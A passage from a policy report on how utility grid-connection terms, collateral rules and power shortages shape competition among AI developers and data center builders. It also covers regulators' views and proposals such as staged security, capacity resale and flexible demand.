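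Renting also moves much of the long commitment onto the builder. In the deal Epoch AI studied, Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, the first lease on the building runs for ten. A builder with a ten-year lease and a 12-year utility contract in Ohio would have to cover the last two years itself, which would cost about $69 million for a 500-megawatt site. Builders will try to charge higher rents to cover that risk, but the amount is too small to change what an AI developer can afford.

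### Waiting for power that others have reserved

Delays in getting power cost a developer much more than a higher electricity price. Brookings' *Boom or bust* reports that new plants and transmission lines often take as long as a decade. On the cautious assumptions used for Memphis, a 1-gigawatt site has about $2 billion a year left after paying for chips, buildings and staff, so each month of delay costs about $167 million. A 20 percent higher electricity price would add $118 million over a whole year.

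Waiting for power also puts a developer further behind its rivals. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a rival had matched OpenAI's capacity at the start of either year but added none while it waited for power, it would have ended that year with about a third of OpenAI's capacity.

Companies that signed early have an advantage. In Ohio, they keep their older contracts, which have lower minimum payments than newcomers face. Even under the new terms, holding unused capacity is cheap. A company that reserves 500 megawatts and uses only 300 pays for 125 megawatts it doesn't use, which costs about $10 million a year. The 200 megawatts it leaves idle could bring in $2 billion a year at 2025 rental prices. Minimum payments may discourage small speculators, but they won't make a rich company give up capacity it might want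 later.

No public record shows a company reserving power to keep a competitor out. AEP Ohio doesn't publish the names of the companies in its queue, so such conduct would be hard to detect.

In one well-documented counterexample, Anthropic now rents the entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes directly with Anthropic. SpaceX evidently valued the rent more than the chance to hold Anthropic back. But Anthropic may be paying a large premium that a smaller developer might not be able to afford.

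A local power shortage also does limited harm because developers can train models elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that companies can train models far from their users because training doesn't require a fast response. A developer that can't get power in Columbus can look to other places such as Texas, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions as a favored state because it has plenty of gas and less red tape. Only a shortage in many regions at once would shut out a well-funded developer.

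### Renting from a rival

Google sells computing to Anthropic, has invested in it and competes with it through Gemini. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, studied partnerships of this kind in 2025. According to the OECD's summary, they were concerned that the partnerships could affect access to computing and engineers, make it costly for an AI developer to switch providers, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a rival.

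The developer may also lose some control over computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes models that customers use through a cloud company's own service. The developer shares the revenue and may be unable to move that computing to its research when it needs more.

Strict grid terms could make this dependence worse. If independent builders can't get connected, AI developers have fewer companies to rent computing from, and hyperscalers can charge more or serve their own AI divisions first. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Although the hyperscalers' share of computing rose by eight percentage points, utilities proposed most of the new tariffs only in 2025, near the end of that period, and the data centers opening then had signed for power years earlier.

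OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced their dependence on any single computing provider. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX as providers in 2026, and OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon after long relying on Microsoft. Both developers increased their computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. Smaller developers have less to offer providers and would lose more if independent data center builders disappeared.

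The largest AI developers may soon have to deal with utilities directly. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI labs "are becoming hyperscalers." A lab that builds its own data centers has to meet the utility's credit terms itself.

### What competition authorities have said

The French competition authority, which has looked at the question most directly, concluded that difficulty in connecting to the grid and uncertainty over energy prices "may affect the sector's competitive dynamics." According to Mondaq's *French Competition Authority's new thinking*, a summary of the study, the authority treats electricity and land as potential barriers to entry and cites waits of up to five to seven years for a connection. The authority wants all operators to have fair access to suitable sites and to attractively priced nuclear power. It also thinks demand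 for AI that uses less energy could help smaller companies compete.

In The Regulatory Review's *Competition Powers Growth and Affordable Electricity* (2026), Abigail Slater, then head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, wrote that many technology companies' power deals add generation and improve reliability. When the division reviews mergers, it asks whether a deal would shut out competitors, raise their costs or block their access to the market. *Power Play*, a law firm article on Mondaq, calls Slater's article the division's most detailed public statement on the subject.

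That approach would apply if a hyperscaler bought a power company, for example. It is much less relevant to a tariff that a state commission has approved, because American courts generally exempt conduct from federal antitrust law when a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises it. A small builder harmed by a collateral rule would probably have to fight it before the utility commission.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, expects data centers' power use to become a major antitrust issue. In *Kanter's Wrong*, published by the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Steidler disputes this and argues for less regulation so that companies can build.

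No one appears to have published an estimate of how utility terms affect the number of AI developers or the prices they charge. The OECD noted in a paper on AI infrastructure that there had been little discussion of competition policy and AI computing.

### The case for strict terms

Strict terms may help serious newcomers. During AEP Ohio's freeze, even a well-funded entrant could not sign up for a new connection in central Ohio. The freeze ended with the new tariff, which probably also drove out many speculative requests. With fewer of those to study, a utility can plan around the real projects. But new connections there are still years away, so entrants have so far gained only a place in a shorter queue.

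Lenient terms are also an expensive way to help small companies. In the first section's example, a 250-megawatt data center needed a new power plant, and households covered $100 million a year of the cost of serving it. At the same rate, households would cover $800 million a year for a company with 2,000 megawatts and $10 million a year for a startup with 25 megawatts. Both companies would save the same amount per megawatt, so the gap between their costs per megawatt would stay the same.

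This argument is strong against underpricing lines and power plants. It is weaker against relaxing collateral, because the burden of collateral depends on a company's credit as well as its size. A small builder that pays the full cost of its connection could still benefit from posting security later or in a different form.

### Protecting households at less cost to small builders

The simplest relief is to charge ordinary rates to sites below a certain size. Ohio and Virginia set the threshold at 25 megawatts, and Pennsylvania's model tariff suggests 50. A 25-megawatt site can hold about 10,500 AI chips, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for Nvidia's current systems. That is useful to a company that adapts or runs existing models, but 25 megawatts is little more than 1 percent of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A higher threshold would help many small cloud companies, but it wouldn't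 make it easier to start developing frontier models.

Security that grows with the utility's spending would help at any size. In the staged example from the previous discussion of collateral, the builder of a $200 million substation and line posts $10 million at first, then $70 million, then the full amount. Suppose each stage lasts a year and the builder borrows the money:

| Builder's interest rate | Full security from the start, three years | Staged security, three years |
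|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $30 million | $14 million |
| 10 percent | $60 million | $28 million |

The weaker builder still pays twice as much, but its disadvantage shrinks from $30 million to $14 million, and other customers are still protected from having to pay for what the utility has spent. Private lenders already work this way. The investors financing Anthropic's chips release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never far exceeds the value of the collateral.

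Resale could free capacity that its holder doesn't need. AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to a quarter of its reserved capacity but forbids payment for the capacity itself. The company that reserved 500 megawatts and uses 300 could transfer 125 and save about $9 million a year, which is hardly worth the trouble for a hyperscaler. Unlimited resale would give it a much stronger reason to sell, but would also reward speculators for joining the queue. A commission could allow a capped payment, or let the utility take back capacity that a customer has left unused for several years. Households would be no worse off if the new holder had to post the same security.

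If data centers that can cut their demand were connected to the grid faster, builders could offer flexibility instead of cash. A 1-gigawatt site that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose about $57 million in annual revenue at 2025 prices. Opening a year earlier would be worth about $2 billion, more than 30 years of such losses. Households would benefit too, because the utility could put off building power plants and lines needed only for those hours.

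The equipment for adjusting a data center's power demand largely exists. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Barrier to Bridge* that AI data centers already have batteries, power electronics and job-scheduling software, which can adjust demand over periods from milliseconds to hours. They also warn that training makes thousands of chips start and stop together, so a site's demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. A utility would need firm limits on those swings and the ability to disconnect a site that exceeded them.

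Flexibility doesn't suit every small company. A developer can pause a training run more easily than a service its customers are using, and a neocloud that has promised its tenants uninterrupted computing would have to buy backup power. PJM's plan failed partly because only new data centers would have faced power cuts. A state could avoid that problem by making its offer voluntary and opening it to existing data centers, so that an established company willing to cut its own demand could free up grid capacity for a newcomer.
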